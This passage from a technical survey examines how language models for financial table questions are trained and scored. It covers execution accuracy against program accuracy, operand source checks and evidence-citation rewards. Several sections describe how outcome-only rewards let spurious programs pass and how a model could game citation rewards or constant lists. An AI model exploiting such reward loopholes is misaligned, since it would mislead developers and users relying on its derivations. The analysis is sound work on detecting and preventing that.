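Jin and colleagues' *Table-r1* uses Python and GRPO, and lets the model answer in text when a program seems unnecessary. They used the same two base models as Cao and colleagues, and trained them first to work out how one table layout had been turned into another, then to imitate Python solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and finally with the reward. They didn't test on FinQA. The table shows Qwen's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, HiTab and AIT-QA, with each answer chosen by a vote among five.

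| Version | WikiTableQuestions | HiTab | AIT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5 | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 76.7 | 89.9 |
| Without imitation | 71.1 | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| Without the reward stage | 71.7 | 70.4 | 83.3 |
| Without the text option | 75.1 | 73.6 | 86.4 |

The reward stage added between 4.8 and 6.6 points on these tests, less than imitation added. The model used programs for 95% of WikiTableQuestions and 91% of HiTab, but removing the text option still lowered its scores. In one HiTab example, the question asks what percentage of a group of donors planned to claim a tax credit, and the table contains the answer, 64. The text version copied this number, while the program found the same cell but subtracted its value from 100 and returned 36.

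Jin and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO after imitation raised accuracy from voting but lowered that share. Cao and colleagues' formulas show a similar lack of variety. On FinQA, at least one of ten formulas was right for 72.01% of questions, barely more than the 70.10% from voting.

A small student experiment found the same tradeoff on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with half a billion parameters solved 55.1% of puzzles on the first try after training with an ordinary correctness reward. When trained to write short programs, with partial credit for valid ones, it solved 61.3%. With 16 tries, the program-writing version did worse, solving 72% against 78%. The test had only 50 puzzles, and the prompt changed along with the reward, so this is only an analogy.

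Loss of variety matters because a model that has converged on a spurious program may rarely write the correct one. Even a reward that could distinguish the two would then have few correct programs to reinforce.

### Keeping only programs that match the gold answer

The same equality test can select training examples instead of providing a reward. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, using 8,268 TAT-QA questions with written derivations, 6,603 of them for training.

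Dong and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, each training question with its gold derivation and had it write a Python program. They ran each program and kept it only if it returned exactly the gold answer and the right scale, such as thousands or millions. This left 5,190 programs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student model to write those programs from the page and question alone.

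Next, the student tried the 1,413 questions on which the teacher had failed. It wrote five programs for each, and Dong and colleagues kept those that passed the same test. The best version of the student wrote passing programs for 979 of the questions, and the researchers added those questions to the training data for a second round.

| Model | Exact match on 831 test questions |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 46.33 |
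| Teacher | 69.55 |
| Teacher, shown the gold derivation | 78.46 |
| Student after the first round | 84.72 |
| Student after the second round | 87.00 |

This is supervised fine-tuning, but like an execution reward, the test checks only the program's result, so it can let spurious programs into the training data. This is less likely in the first round, because the teacher can translate the gold derivation into Python. The second round doesn't provide the derivation and allows five tries per question. If a wrong program had a 2% chance of matching the answer by coincidence, the chance of at least one match in five independent tries would be almost 10%. Dong and colleagues don't report checking the recovered programs by hand, so the number of spurious ones is unknown.

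The student probably beat the teacher partly because it had learned TAT-QA's conventions. Before training, it made 445 errors, 122 of them in scale alone. After the second round, it made 108 errors, 22 of them in scale alone. Correcting the scale therefore accounts for at least 100 of the 337 errors that training removed. A student trained on written solutions that passed the same answer test might have learned the scales equally well, but Dong and colleagues didn't train one.

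## Execution accuracy and program accuracy as scoring standards

An execution reward accepts any program that returns the gold answer. Chen and colleagues, who created FinQA, thought that too lenient even for scoring finished models, because people who rely on financial figures need to see where they came from. They therefore proposed both execution accuracy, which compares results, and program accuracy, which compares calculations. Developers can use either comparison as a reward, so errors in either one matter for training too.

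### How to calculate each score

For $N$ questions, let $p_i$ be the model's program for question $i$, $T_i$ the table, $g_i$ the gold program and $a_i$ the gold answer. Then

$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{run}(p_i, T_i) = a_i\big] \qquad \text{program accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p_i \equiv g_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\equiv$ means "is mathematically equivalent to".

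FinQA's public scoring script measures execution accuracy by running the model's program, rounding the result to five decimal places and checking that it equals the stored result of the gold program. A program that won't run counts as wrong. The script checks program accuracy in four steps.

1. Give each operand in the gold program a symbol, and use the same symbols for the operands in the model's program.
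2. Replace every reference such as `#0` with the step it refers to, until each program is a single expression.
3. Simplify both expressions with algebra software.
4. Accept the model's program if the two expressions are now the same.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that do the same steps in a different order. The first adds $a_1$ and $a_2$, then adds $a_3$ and $a_4$, and subtracts the second sum from the first. The other program starts with the sum of $a_3$ and $a_4$, with those two operands swapped, but it still subtracts that sum from the sum of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

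Expanding the references gives $(a_1 + a_2) - (a_3 + a_4)$ for the first program and $(a_1 + a_2) - (a_4 + a_3)$ for the second. Both simplify to $a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4$, so they count as equivalent.

The same method works on the debt question that Sun and colleagues used to criticize imitation. If $x$ replaces 4.7, $k$ replaces `const_1000` and $y$ replaces 3,794, the gold program is $y/(xk)$ and the alternative is $(y/x)/k$. These are equal, so program accuracy accepts the alternative, which imitation training would have penalized from its first token.

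Other sources define program accuracy more strictly. The FinLLM Leaderboard documentation, which covers financial benchmarks for language models, defines it as the share of programs that exactly match the gold program. Both of the alternatives above would fail under that definition. A program accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the programs were compared.

### Equal numbers and missing operands

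Chen and colleagues do not say whether two equal numbers get the same symbol, and the question about the $42 shares depends on this. A prediction is a list of tokens such as `subtract(`, `5829`, `5735` and `)`, with no record of which cells the numbers came from. The script can distinguish numbers only by how they are written, so it gives both 42s the same symbol.

Let $a$ be 762, $b$ be 42 and $c$ be 713. The gold program becomes

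$$\frac{cb - ab}{ab} = \frac{c - a}{a}$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the model's program, which ignores the price. The price cancels in the algebra just as it does in the arithmetic, so program accuracy accepts the spurious derivation. If the 2010 price had been $45, it would have had its own symbol $d$, and $(cd - ab)/(ab)$ would not have simplified to $(c - a)/a$. But in that case the program's result would have been wrong as well, and execution accuracy would have caught the mistake without any algebra.

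Chen and colleagues nevertheless list this program among their model's errors. Perhaps someone noticed it while reading the programs, or an earlier version of the check was stricter.

The description also doesn't specify what happens when the model uses an operand that the gold program lacks. The script rejects such a program without trying to simplify it. This makes little difference when the operand is the wrong figure, but it also excludes programs with extra operands that don't affect the answer. One of the equivalent programs in Sun and colleagues' training data adds 6 to the answer and then subtracts it. Simplifying the program would remove both steps, but the script rejects it before that because `const_6` isn't in the gold program.

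Program accuracy can reject a program that differs from the gold program only in notation. One FinQA question asks for American Airlines' total operating expenses in 2018, when fuel cost $9,896 million and made up 23.6% of the total. The gold program is `divide(9896, 23.6%)`. A model that writes `divide(9896, 0.236)` gets the same result, about $41.9 billion, but 0.236 doesn't match the gold operand `23.6%`.

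### Where the two scores go wrong

The table applies both scores to programs for questions from FinQA, apart from the invented yes/no question in the fifth row.

| Model's program | Derivation | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share count, for the change in total value | spurious | accept | accept |
| Entergy's growth as `divide(959.2, 991.1), subtract(#0, const_1)` | valid | accept | reject |
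| Entergy's growth from the four listed causes of change | valid | accept | reject |
| American Airlines' expenses with 0.236 for 23.6% | valid | accept | reject |
| Compare profits to answer whether revenue rose, when both fell | spurious | accept | reject |
| Citigroup's growth, correctly calculated | valid | reject | reject |

The second row would fail even if the script allowed new operands. Program accuracy replaces constants with symbols too, so the software receives $x/y - k$ without the value of $k$. The gold program is $(x - y)/y$, which equals $x/y - k$ only when $k = 1$.

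Averages cause a similar problem. If the gold program adds three years of figures and divides by `const_3`, a model could instead apply `table-average` to a row containing exactly those three years. The result is the same, but the script treats the table operation as one symbol and doesn't expand it into a sum.

Program accuracy has a clear advantage in the fifth row, because it rejects the wrong comparison unless the profit figures equal the revenue figures. It also catches other coincidences that involve different numbers, such as copying a printed total that covers too much when the question calls for a sum.

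### What the gap between the scores contains

Equivalent programs return the same result. FinQA's scoring uses the gold program's result as the gold answer, so a program that passes the program test should also pass the execution test, and program accuracy can't be higher than execution accuracy. The gap between them is the share of questions where the result was right but the program didn't match.

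To see what that includes, suppose every gold program is correct and divide the programs with right results into four groups. Let $m$ be the share of questions with a valid program that matches the gold one, $v$ the share with a valid alternative that doesn't match, $s_1$ the share with a spurious program that doesn't match, and $s_2$ the share with a spurious program that does, as in the $42 case. Then

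$$\text{execution accuracy} = m + v + s_1 + s_2, \qquad \text{program accuracy} = m + s_2, \qquad \text{gap} = v + s_1$$

A developer would like to know $m + v$, the share of questions answered with a valid derivation, but neither score measures it. Scores of 70% execution accuracy and 67% program accuracy could come from a model that derived all its right answers properly, or from one with 3% of its programs right by luck. The two scores also can't detect $s_2$, since those programs pass both tests.

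Researchers who recover formulas from data use the same two tests. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for that task, treats the algebraic test as a lower bound on the true success rate, because it can miss equivalent formulas but never accepts different ones. The numeric test, which compares the formulas' values, gives an upper bound. FinQA's execution accuracy is likewise an upper bound on $m + v$ if the gold programs are correct. But program accuracy isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because equal numbers share a symbol, so different calculations can pass.

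ERBench also compared the two tests on pairs of physics formulas. Both tests classified every pair correctly, but the algebraic test took 2.55 seconds on average and the numeric test took 0.03 seconds. FinQA's expressions are shorter and should simplify faster, but the difference in speed could still matter in training, where every question needs several checks.

### Experts, crowd workers and the 2021 model

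If the gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy mostly measured bad reasoning, it should be much smaller for finance professionals than for everyone else. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures and Sun and colleagues' results for two later systems. The last column gives the gap as a percentage of correct results, because some rows have many more correct results than others.

| Who or what answered | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap in points | Gap as % of right results |
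|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 91.16 | 87.49 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 50.68 | 48.17 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| Best 2021 model | 61.24 | 58.86 | 2.38 | 3.9 |
| The same model, given the supporting facts | 70.00 | 68.76 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| ELASTIC, rerun | 62.16 | 57.54 | 4.62 | 7.4 |
| APOLLO, several models combined | 71.07 | 68.94 | 2.13 | 3.0 |

The two professionals have a larger average gap between execution and program accuracy than the 2021 model, 3.67 points against 2.38, but this is weak evidence that they reason worse. The difference could easily be chance, because they answered only 200 questions and their gap amounts to about seven questions each. Their individual gaps also differed considerably, at 2.81 and 4.53 points.

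People can also be expected to write more valid alternatives than the model, which had learned from 6,251 gold programs how FinQA's annotators tend to write them. The professionals had no such training, so they were freer to solve a problem in their own way. Chen and colleagues' figures support this. The two professionals agreed on 92.65% of results but only 86.76% of programs, which suggests that on about 6% of the questions they reached the same number by calculations that the check didn't consider equivalent. Most of those were presumably two acceptable methods.

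Subtracting the professionals' gap from a model's therefore doesn't give the model's rate of spurious programs. A model that imitates the annotators closely should write fewer valid alternatives than a professional, so more of its gap could be spurious. A model that has never seen FinQA's programs might have a large gap because, like the professionals, it writes valid programs that differ from the annotators'.

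The gap between the model's execution accuracy and program accuracy roughly halved when Chen and colleagues gave it the supporting facts instead of having it search for them. With fewer irrelevant numbers to use, the model may have reached the right answer by luck less often. But the change would also remove valid alternative programs that use other parts of the page, so the result doesn't establish why the gap narrowed.

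Breaking the 2021 model's results down by type of question gives some idea of where mismatches come from.

| Type of question | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap as % of right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step program | 67.61 | 65.28 | 3.4 |
| Two-step program | 59.08 | 56.37 | 4.6 |
| Three or more steps | 22.78 | 21.52 | 5.5 |
| Program with a constant | 43.88 | 39.80 | 9.3 |
| Text only | 54.86 | 53.70 | 2.1 |
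| Table only | 67.38 | 64.48 | 4.3 |

Longer programs allow more ways to reach the same result, but the gap for programs with three or more steps comes from a single question. The gap is more noticeable for programs with constants. Averages and unit conversions can often be written with or without a particular constant, and the script rejects any constant the annotator didn't use. I suspect that valid alternatives explain much of the 9.3%.

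The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. ELASTIC, a 2022 model, originally reported 68.96% execution accuracy. Sun and colleagues found a serious data leak in its code, and their rerun gave 62.16%. That is still slightly better than the 2021 model on execution accuracy, but ELASTIC is 1.3 points worse on program accuracy. The 6.8-point drop after the leak was fixed is larger than the gap between the two models on either score. FinQA also had a leak, and its introduction still gives its model's accuracy as 65.05% instead of the corrected 61.24%.

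### The nested form and faulty gold programs

An obvious way to reduce false rejects is to store several correct programs for each question. FinQA has a second program field, `program_re`, which might seem to do this. Chu, Nguyen Ba and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Numerical Reasoning in Vietnamese Financial Question Answering through Program-Centric Policy Optimization*, report that about 40% of the items have this field and describe its contents as alternative correct programs. Their example is a question about the five-year return on Citigroup's shares:

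```
subtract(193.5, const_100), divide(#0, const_100)
divide(subtract(193.5, const_100), const_100)
```

These are the same calculation. The second version puts the subtraction inside the division instead of referring to it as `#0`, and FinQA's documentation describes the field as the program in nested format. One-step items also have this field, but their two forms are identical.

That probably explains the 40%. Chu and colleagues added 3,407 nested versions to FinQA's 8,281 programs, an increase of 41.1%, and 40.9% of FinQA's programs have more than one step. Training on both forms may still help a model handle different notation, but it wouldn't make program accuracy more lenient, because the script expands the references before comparing programs and both forms give the same expression.

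Adding a second reference program doesn't help if the first is wrong. One question asks for a company's interest expense in 2009, but the page only says that a change of 100 basis points, or one percentage point, in a benchmark interest rate would change annual interest expense by $3.8 million. The annotator's written answer is 380, apparently from dividing 3.8 by 1%, which gives the size of the debt in millions of dollars rather than the interest on it. The reference program, `divide(100, 100), divide(3.8, #0)`, returns 3.8 instead of 380. A model that reproduces it gets credit for both execution and program accuracy without answering the question.

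Some gold programs are reasonable but follow a different convention from the rest. For one company, deferred acquisition payments fell from $34.8 million to $1.2 million, and the question asks for the percentage decrease. The gold program multiplies the fraction by 100 and returns 96.55. On the Entergy question, the gold program stops at the fraction, −0.03219. A model that follows the Entergy convention on both questions would return 0.96552 for the payments and fail on both execution accuracy and program accuracy, even though its derivation is valid.

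Tang and colleagues corrected about 7% of the answers they checked in the Python version of FinQA, which is larger than the overall gap between execution and program accuracy for either the professionals or the 2021 model. With this many errors, execution accuracy is no longer a strict upper bound on the share of valid derivations, because a valid derivation can fail both tests.

### The same dispute over database queries

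Researchers who train models to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, face the same choice. Suppose the question asks which companies had revenue above $900 million, and the reference query uses the condition `revenue > 900`. A model might write `900 < revenue`, which means the same thing but doesn't match the reference text. It might also write `revenue >= 900`, which is wrong but returns the right companies unless a company had revenue of exactly $900 million.

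*LYNX* (2026), a system that writes SQL, uses execution accuracy for two benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Lite, and defines it essentially as FinQA does. As in FinQA, a wrong query can still match the correct result, but this is less likely when the result is a long list of companies than when it is a single number. LYNX also describes Soft-F1, a score that gives partial credit for the cells that two results share.

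Comparing SQL queries themselves is harder than comparing FinQA programs, because SQL has joins, nested queries and missing values. As with Python programs, no procedure can decide in every case whether two queries are equivalent.

In program synthesis, software searches for the program a user has in mind, and candidates that agree on a few inputs can still be wrong. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compares its method with others that discard candidate programs until the remaining ones all behave alike on a fixed set of inputs, then pick one at random. When the researchers checked the chosen programs by hand, those methods had missed the intended program in roughly 25% of tasks in one group and 15% in another. FinQA's execution accuracy is a weaker test because it uses only one table per question, although a language model's choice of program is also much better than a random one.

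### Recent scores on FinQA

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 score higher than APOLLO, but most of them come with only one of the two scores.

| System | Year | Share of answers correct | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO, several models combined | 2022 | 71.07 | 68.94 |
| Fin-R1 | 2025 | 76.0 | not reported |
| Vote among text answers and spreadsheet formulas | 2025 | 84.22 or 80.47 | not reported |
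| FinAgent-RAG with DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 | 76.81 | 73.58 |
| FinAgent-RAG with GPT-4o | 2026 | 79.13 | not reported |

Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) present FinAgent-RAG in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*. It searches for evidence, writes Python, checks the answer and searches again if necessary, up to three times. Its task is harder than the other systems' because it has to find the evidence among 52,847 passages from FinQA's reports instead of starting from the right page. But Shu and colleagues accept any result within 1% of the gold answer, which is looser than FinQA's script, and Fin-R1's score depends on a judge model. Because of these differences, the order of the systems in the table doesn't mean much. All of them also use models well behind the best of late 2026.

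FinAgent-RAG's program accuracy is difficult to interpret. Shu and colleagues define it as whether the program matches the gold program, but they report a score of 69.87% for a version that reasons only in prose. Prose has to be converted into a program before it can be compared, so the score depends partly on the conversion. The gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy is also nearly the same for all nine systems in their main comparison, from 2.92 to 3.23 points, although execution accuracy ranges from 53.27% to 76.81%. One would expect the gap to grow with execution accuracy, because a system with more correct results has more chances to reach one through a program that doesn't match the gold program.

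They sorted the full system's 266 wrong results by type, and only 25 were arithmetic errors, compared with 208 for a simpler system. But the 3.23-point gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy implies about 37 further questions on which the result was right and the program didn't match. Execution accuracy counts these as correct, so the error analysis leaves them out, though they are the cases where a reader would most like to know what the program did.

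Papers probably leave out program accuracy mainly because FinQA's script requires a program in FinQA's DSL, whereas most current models write Python or prose. The omission was already visible in 2022 and 2023. Sun and colleagues' comparison gives program accuracy for nearly every trained model on FinQA's test set but for none of the prompted ones, including GPT-4. A developer could translate simple Python into the DSL, but a failed translation would look like a failed program. Program accuracy also puts prompted models at a disadvantage, since they haven't learned the annotators' habits and will more often write a valid alternative program.

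A competition can avoid the translation problem by requiring everyone to submit programs in the same language. The Vietnamese VLSP 2025 competition did this and ranked teams by program accuracy alone. Chu and colleagues, who won, defend this ranking by arguing that a right answer has no value if the program is wrong. The runner-up had higher execution accuracy, so the choice of score decided the result. The ranking does not establish that the winner's programs were more often valid, because a program can lose points under this rule just for being written differently from the annotator's.

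## Checking that operands come from the table and text

An execution reward depends only on a program's result, so the numbers in the program can come from anywhere. An operand source check tests whether those numbers come from the table and text, and developers can choose from three levels of strictness.

- The weakest check accepts an operand if the number appears anywhere on the page.
- The middle check accepts it only if the number appears in the supporting facts, the rows and sentences that annotators marked as necessary.
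- The strict check requires the program to name the cell or sentence behind each operand. The number must be there, and an annotator must have recorded that place as the right one.

Let $X(p)$ be the set of numbers typed into program $p$, leaving out listed constants and results of earlier steps. Let $N(D)$ be the numbers on the page and $N(F)$ the numbers in the supporting facts. The first two checks are then

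$$\text{weakest: } X(p) \subseteq N(D) \qquad\qquad \text{middle: } X(p) \subseteq N(F)$$

In the strict check, each operand is a pair $(x, \ell)$ of a number and a location. An operand passes if the value at $\ell$ is $x$ and $\ell$ is one of the annotated locations. The simplest way to use any of these checks in training is to give the execution reward only to programs that also pass the check.

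The table applies the three checks to cases based on questions from earlier sections.

| Program | Derivation | Weakest | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `multiply(-0.0643, const_1)`, a typed-in answer | none | reject | reject | reject |
| Gross profit used in place of revenue | wrong row | accept | reject | reject |
| Kellogg's 2013 profit growth measured from 2011 | wrong year | accept | accept | reject |
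| The 2009 share price used for 2010, both $42 | wrong year | accept | accept | reject |
| Change in share count, for the change in total value | spurious | accept | accept | accept |
| Entergy's growth from the four listed causes of change | valid | accept | reject | reject |

The middle check misses the Kellogg mistake because FinQA's annotators marked whole rows, and the profit row contains 2,098 for 2013, 2,014 for 2012 and 2,109 for 2011. Sentences have the same problem. In the debt example from Sun and colleagues, the sentence that gives total debt of $4.7 billion for 2017 also gives $6.6 billion for 2016. Still, the marked facts are usually a small part of the page. Chen and colleagues report that 46.30% of FinQA's questions need one row or sentence, 42.63% need two and 11.07% need more.

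Restricting the operands leaves fewer wrong calculations that could match the answer by chance. Twenty numbers on a page allow 1,140 one-step calculations, and under the earlier assumptions about 3.3 of them would match a given answer within 1%. If the supporting facts contain four numbers, there are only 36 calculations and about 0.1 expected chance matches. With just the two correct cells, there are six calculations and about 0.02 expected chance matches. Real mistakes are less random than this, but the middle check clearly removes most of the opportunities for chance matches.

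### The procedure

A source check for FinQA's programs takes five steps.

1. Split the program into operations and list their operands.
2. Set aside references to earlier steps, such as `#0`, and any constants on an approved list.
3. Convert the remaining operands and the numbers on the page to a common format, without currency signs or thousands separators.
4. Look for each operand on the page, in the supporting facts or at the named location, depending on the strength of the check.
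5. Flag every operand that is missing.

The gold program for the debt question is `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)`. The software skips `const_1000` and `#0`, finds 4.7 in the sentence about total debt and 3,794 in the table, and flags nothing.

The search should include the question, since one such as "what if the price rose to $50?" introduces a number. For table operations, the software looks for the row name instead of a number. For Python, it has to collect every number written in the code, including those assigned to variables.

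### FinQANet and UniRPG

Some early systems didn't need a separate check because their design restricted the operands. FinQANet, the program-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced with FinQA, can take operands only from the question, the facts its retriever selected, the listed constants and the results of earlier steps.

Chen and colleagues gave the model only the three facts that the retriever ranked highest, which left it fewer numbers to confuse. Those three contained 89.66% of the facts needed. The top five would have contained 93.63%, but longer inputs made the programs worse. A version that read the whole report using Longformer, a model designed for long documents, scored 21.90%. FinQANet, using a base-sized model that read only the selected facts, scored 56.10%. The two used different pretrained models, so the number of irrelevant figures may not explain the whole difference.

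FinQANet's programs would all pass the weakest source check, yet its best version got 38.76% of the test questions wrong. For a question about the net change in American Water Works' tax positions in 2014, it incorrectly generated `subtract(27229, 53818)`. The second number is the increase for 2014, but the first is the increase for 2013. The two rows have almost identical labels, and a reader can tell the years apart only from the dated balances above and below them. FinQANet processed each row separately, without those balances. The middle check would reject 27,229 because the 2013 row isn't needed to answer the question.

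The model in *UniRPG* (Zhou, Bao and colleagues, 2022) copies operands from the input by position. One TAT-QA question asks for the change in basic earnings per share between 2018 and 2019. UniRPG's program is `DIFF(CV(131, 134), CV(135, 138))`, where `CV` copies a cell value and each pair of numbers marks where that value starts and ends in the input. The program subtracts 0.47 from 0.53 and returns 0.06.

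In the row below, diluted earnings per share rose from 0.46 to 0.52, which is also a change of 0.06. A program that copies those cells gets the right answer from the wrong row. TAT-QA's annotations record the coordinates of the right cells, so a strict check could compare positions and reject the program. FinQA's annotations identify only rows and sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also trained UniRPG without the recorded derivations, using every program their search found that matched the answer. There were about eight per question, including the one with diluted earnings. They weighted the programs so that a common type didn't dominate. This model scored 66.1% on the test set, against 67.1% for the model trained on the recorded derivations. The loss is surprisingly small for such noisy training programs, but the score covers only the answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model copied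 from the wrong row.

Copying from the wrong position caused 62% of UniRPG's errors on the development set, compared with 20% for wrong operations. Copying guarantees that a number appears in the table or text, but not that it is the right one.

### Units and constants

Unit conversions complicate a simple number search. The four programs below are for the debt question, where amounts are in billions in the text and millions in the table.

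| Program | Result | Operand flagged |
|---|---|---|
| `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)` | 0.81 | none |
| `divide(3794, 4700)` | 0.81 | 4700 |
| `divide(3.794, 4.7)` | 0.81 | 3.794 |
| `divide(3794, 4.7)` | 807.2 | none |

The search flags two correct programs and passes the only wrong one, which the execution reward still catches. To avoid the two false rejects, a developer could store each number with its unit, so that 4.7 billion also matches 4,700 million. This requires reading units from headings and sentences, and it gives every figure more forms that an unrelated operand might match. It is simpler to require the model to write each conversion as a separate step with a listed constant, as FinQA's annotators did.

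That convention was hard for FinQANet, which scored 43.88% on programs with constants and 61.24% overall. A source check also has to allow counts used as divisors, such as the 3 in a three-year average, or it will reject correct averages. UniRPG mostly avoids the issue because it has an operation for averages, predicts the scale of the answer separately, and needs only 0, 1 and 100 as constants.

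If the list of approved constants is long enough, a program can produce the right answer without using anything from the report. Suppose the list includes 4, 10 and 100, and the gold answer is a growth rate of 0.14. The program `add(const_10, const_4), divide(#0, const_100)` returns 0.14. Requiring at least one operand from the page would block this program, but a model could still add a number from the page and then subtract it. A narrower rule would allow a count as a divisor only if the program has just added that many figures.

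### Negative numbers, repeated values and mental arithmetic

FinQA's processed tables store a bracketed negative number twice. The reduction in American Water Works' tax positions appears as `-36528 ( 36528 )`, and in Hugging Face's copy of the dataset an original entry of (134) appears as `-134 ( 134 )`. If the software reads both numbers, it accepts either sign. This helps because `add(53818, -36528)` and `subtract(53818, 36528)` are the same calculation. The software also accepts `add(53818, 36528)`, but that gives 90,346 instead of 17,290, so an execution reward would normally reject it. A source check can therefore be lenient about signs if the result is also tested.

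When a value appears in two cells, UniRPG's positions show which one the model used. Two recent tools for checking financial AI answers attach more information to each number. *FinVerify* (2026) has a language model supply a word-for-word quotation for every operand, along with its period, unit and company. Ordinary software then checks that the quotation appears in the evidence and contains the number. If either check fails, the operand has no verified source, and the tool does not accept an answer that needs that source. This catches invented quotations, but the model can still assign the wrong period to a real one.

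*VeriFin* (2026) instead uses XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings. It links each operand to a tagged figure with the right accounting concept, period and unit, and takes the value from the filing. The tags would distinguish the 2009 share price from the 2010 share price even though both are $42. The method only works if the figure has a tag.

*NumTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, makes the same distinction by scoring two checks separately. The value check covers digits and arithmetic, while the binding check tests whether a number refers to what the answer says it does. A gross profit figure presented as revenue would pass the value check but fail the binding check.

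The last hard case is a model that does part of the calculation in prose. For the share question, it might first work out the two total values and then write `subtract(29946, 32004), divide(#0, 32004)`. The method is right, but neither total is on the page, so even the weakest check flags both. The check could accept any number that one operation on the page's figures produces, as 713 × 42 produces 29,946, but a page with twenty numbers has 1,140 such results, so many unrelated numbers would pass too. It is probably better to reject the program so that the model learns in training to write out the multiplication. Because a source check flags numbers that aren't on the page, it is also a good defense against typed-in answers, unless the answer happens to be printed there.

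### Rewards for citing the right cells

A developer can give a program partial credit for choosing the right figures, instead of accepting or rejecting it. This is worth trying because finding the figures is a large part of the difficulty. In an experiment with images of FinQA's tables, *MERIT* reports that a model was 57.8% accurate when it had to find the evidence itself and 79.8% when it received the supporting facts.

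Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, proposed a reward based on the overlap between the cells a model cites, $P$, and a reference set, $G$:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} \left(1 + \lambda_1 \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}\right) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{fmt}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the correct format. Because of the multiplication, citing the right cells earns nothing if the answer is wrong. The model cites a cell by its content and column name, without its row. Both $42 prices are in the same column, so the reward is the same whichever one the model meant.

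Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to zero in their main training runs on FinQA and TAT-QA, so the evidence reward did not contribute to those results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only the answer and format rewards improved from 52.40% to 66.87% on FinQA.

*MERIT* uses an F1 score for its evidence reward. Let $N_{\text{pred}}$ be the number of cells the model cites, $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number of reference cells, and $N_{\text{match}}$ the number that agree in row, column and value:

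$$r_{\text{evi}} = \frac{2N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{pred}} + N_{\text{ref}}}$$

The answer reward has a weight of 1, and the rewards for evidence, calculation and format have a weight of 0.5 each, so the total is at most 2.5. The calculation reward runs the model's arithmetic and compares the result with that of a reference calculation, so by itself it is another outcome reward. However, each operand must come from a cited cell or an earlier result.

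Under these rules, a sound derivation for the share question that cites all four cells earns the full 2.5 points. The spurious derivation cites only the two share counts, so its evidence score is $4/6$, or 0.67. It still gets full marks for the answer, calculation and format, for a total of 2.33.

The effect of that small difference depends on the rest of the GRPO group. *MERIT* samples eight attempts per question. If four are sound and four are spurious, dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap, giving advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. If three are sound, three are spurious, and two earn 1 point each for citing the right cells but calculating the wrong answer, the advantages are +0.71, +0.44 and −1.72 respectively, so training also reinforces the spurious derivations.

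A model could also cite the two prices and never use them. *MERIT* requires operands to come from cited cells, but it doesn't require the calculation to use every cited cell, so such an attempt would earn all 2.5 points. A developer can prevent this by taking the citations from the program's operands instead of a separate list.

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *V-tableR1*, use a learned judge for the steps. Their model also reads pictures of tables and writes down the coordinates and value of each cell it uses. A critic model with 32 billion parameters then gives the reasoning a score $r_{\text{proc}}$ between 0 and 1. If the answer is right and the format earns some credit, the reward is

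$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{fmt}} + 1 + \alpha & \text{if } r_{\text{proc}} > \tau_{\text{high}} \\ r_{\text{fmt}} + 1 + \alpha\, r_{\text{proc}} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{low}} \le r_{\text{proc}} \le \tau_{\text{high}} \\ r_{\text{fmt}} + \beta & \text{if } r_{\text{proc}} < \tau_{\text{low}} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a bonus for good reasoning, and $\beta$ is the reduced credit for a right answer with bad reasoning. Wrong answers get no bonus. Jiang and colleagues don't give values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the two thresholds, so readers can't judge the size of the penalty.

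The critic was trained on good solutions and on versions in which another model had corrupted the coordinates and values. This should help it detect wrong cells. It is less clear that it would flag the share-count derivation, in which every quoted cell is correct but two are missing.

Both papers tested what the extra reward added. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Reward added | Tested on | Without | With |
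|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MERIT* | evidence F1 | average of five table datasets | 85.01 | 85.11 |
| *MERIT* | evidence F1 | TAT-QA | 87.18 | 87.05 |
| V-tableR1, 2 billion parameters | critic's score | average of five question-answering datasets | 49.34 | 51.04 |
| V-tableR1, 2 billion parameters | critic's score | average of two fact-checking datasets | 83.12 | 86.12 |

*MERIT*'s evidence reward made almost no difference. On TAT-QA, the only financial dataset in its training, the score dropped by a single question, since the percentages fit a test set of 772 questions. The calculation reward raised the TAT-QA score to 88.08%, about seven questions above the answer reward alone, while all the rewards together gave 87.56%. On FinQA, which was used only for testing, the finished model scored 47.60%, slightly below the 48.55% of the model it started from.

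*MERIT*'s model had learned by imitation to cite cells before this stage, which may have left the reward with little to improve. The comparison also covers only final answers, so the scores wouldn't show whether the evidence reward replaced some spurious derivations with sound ones.

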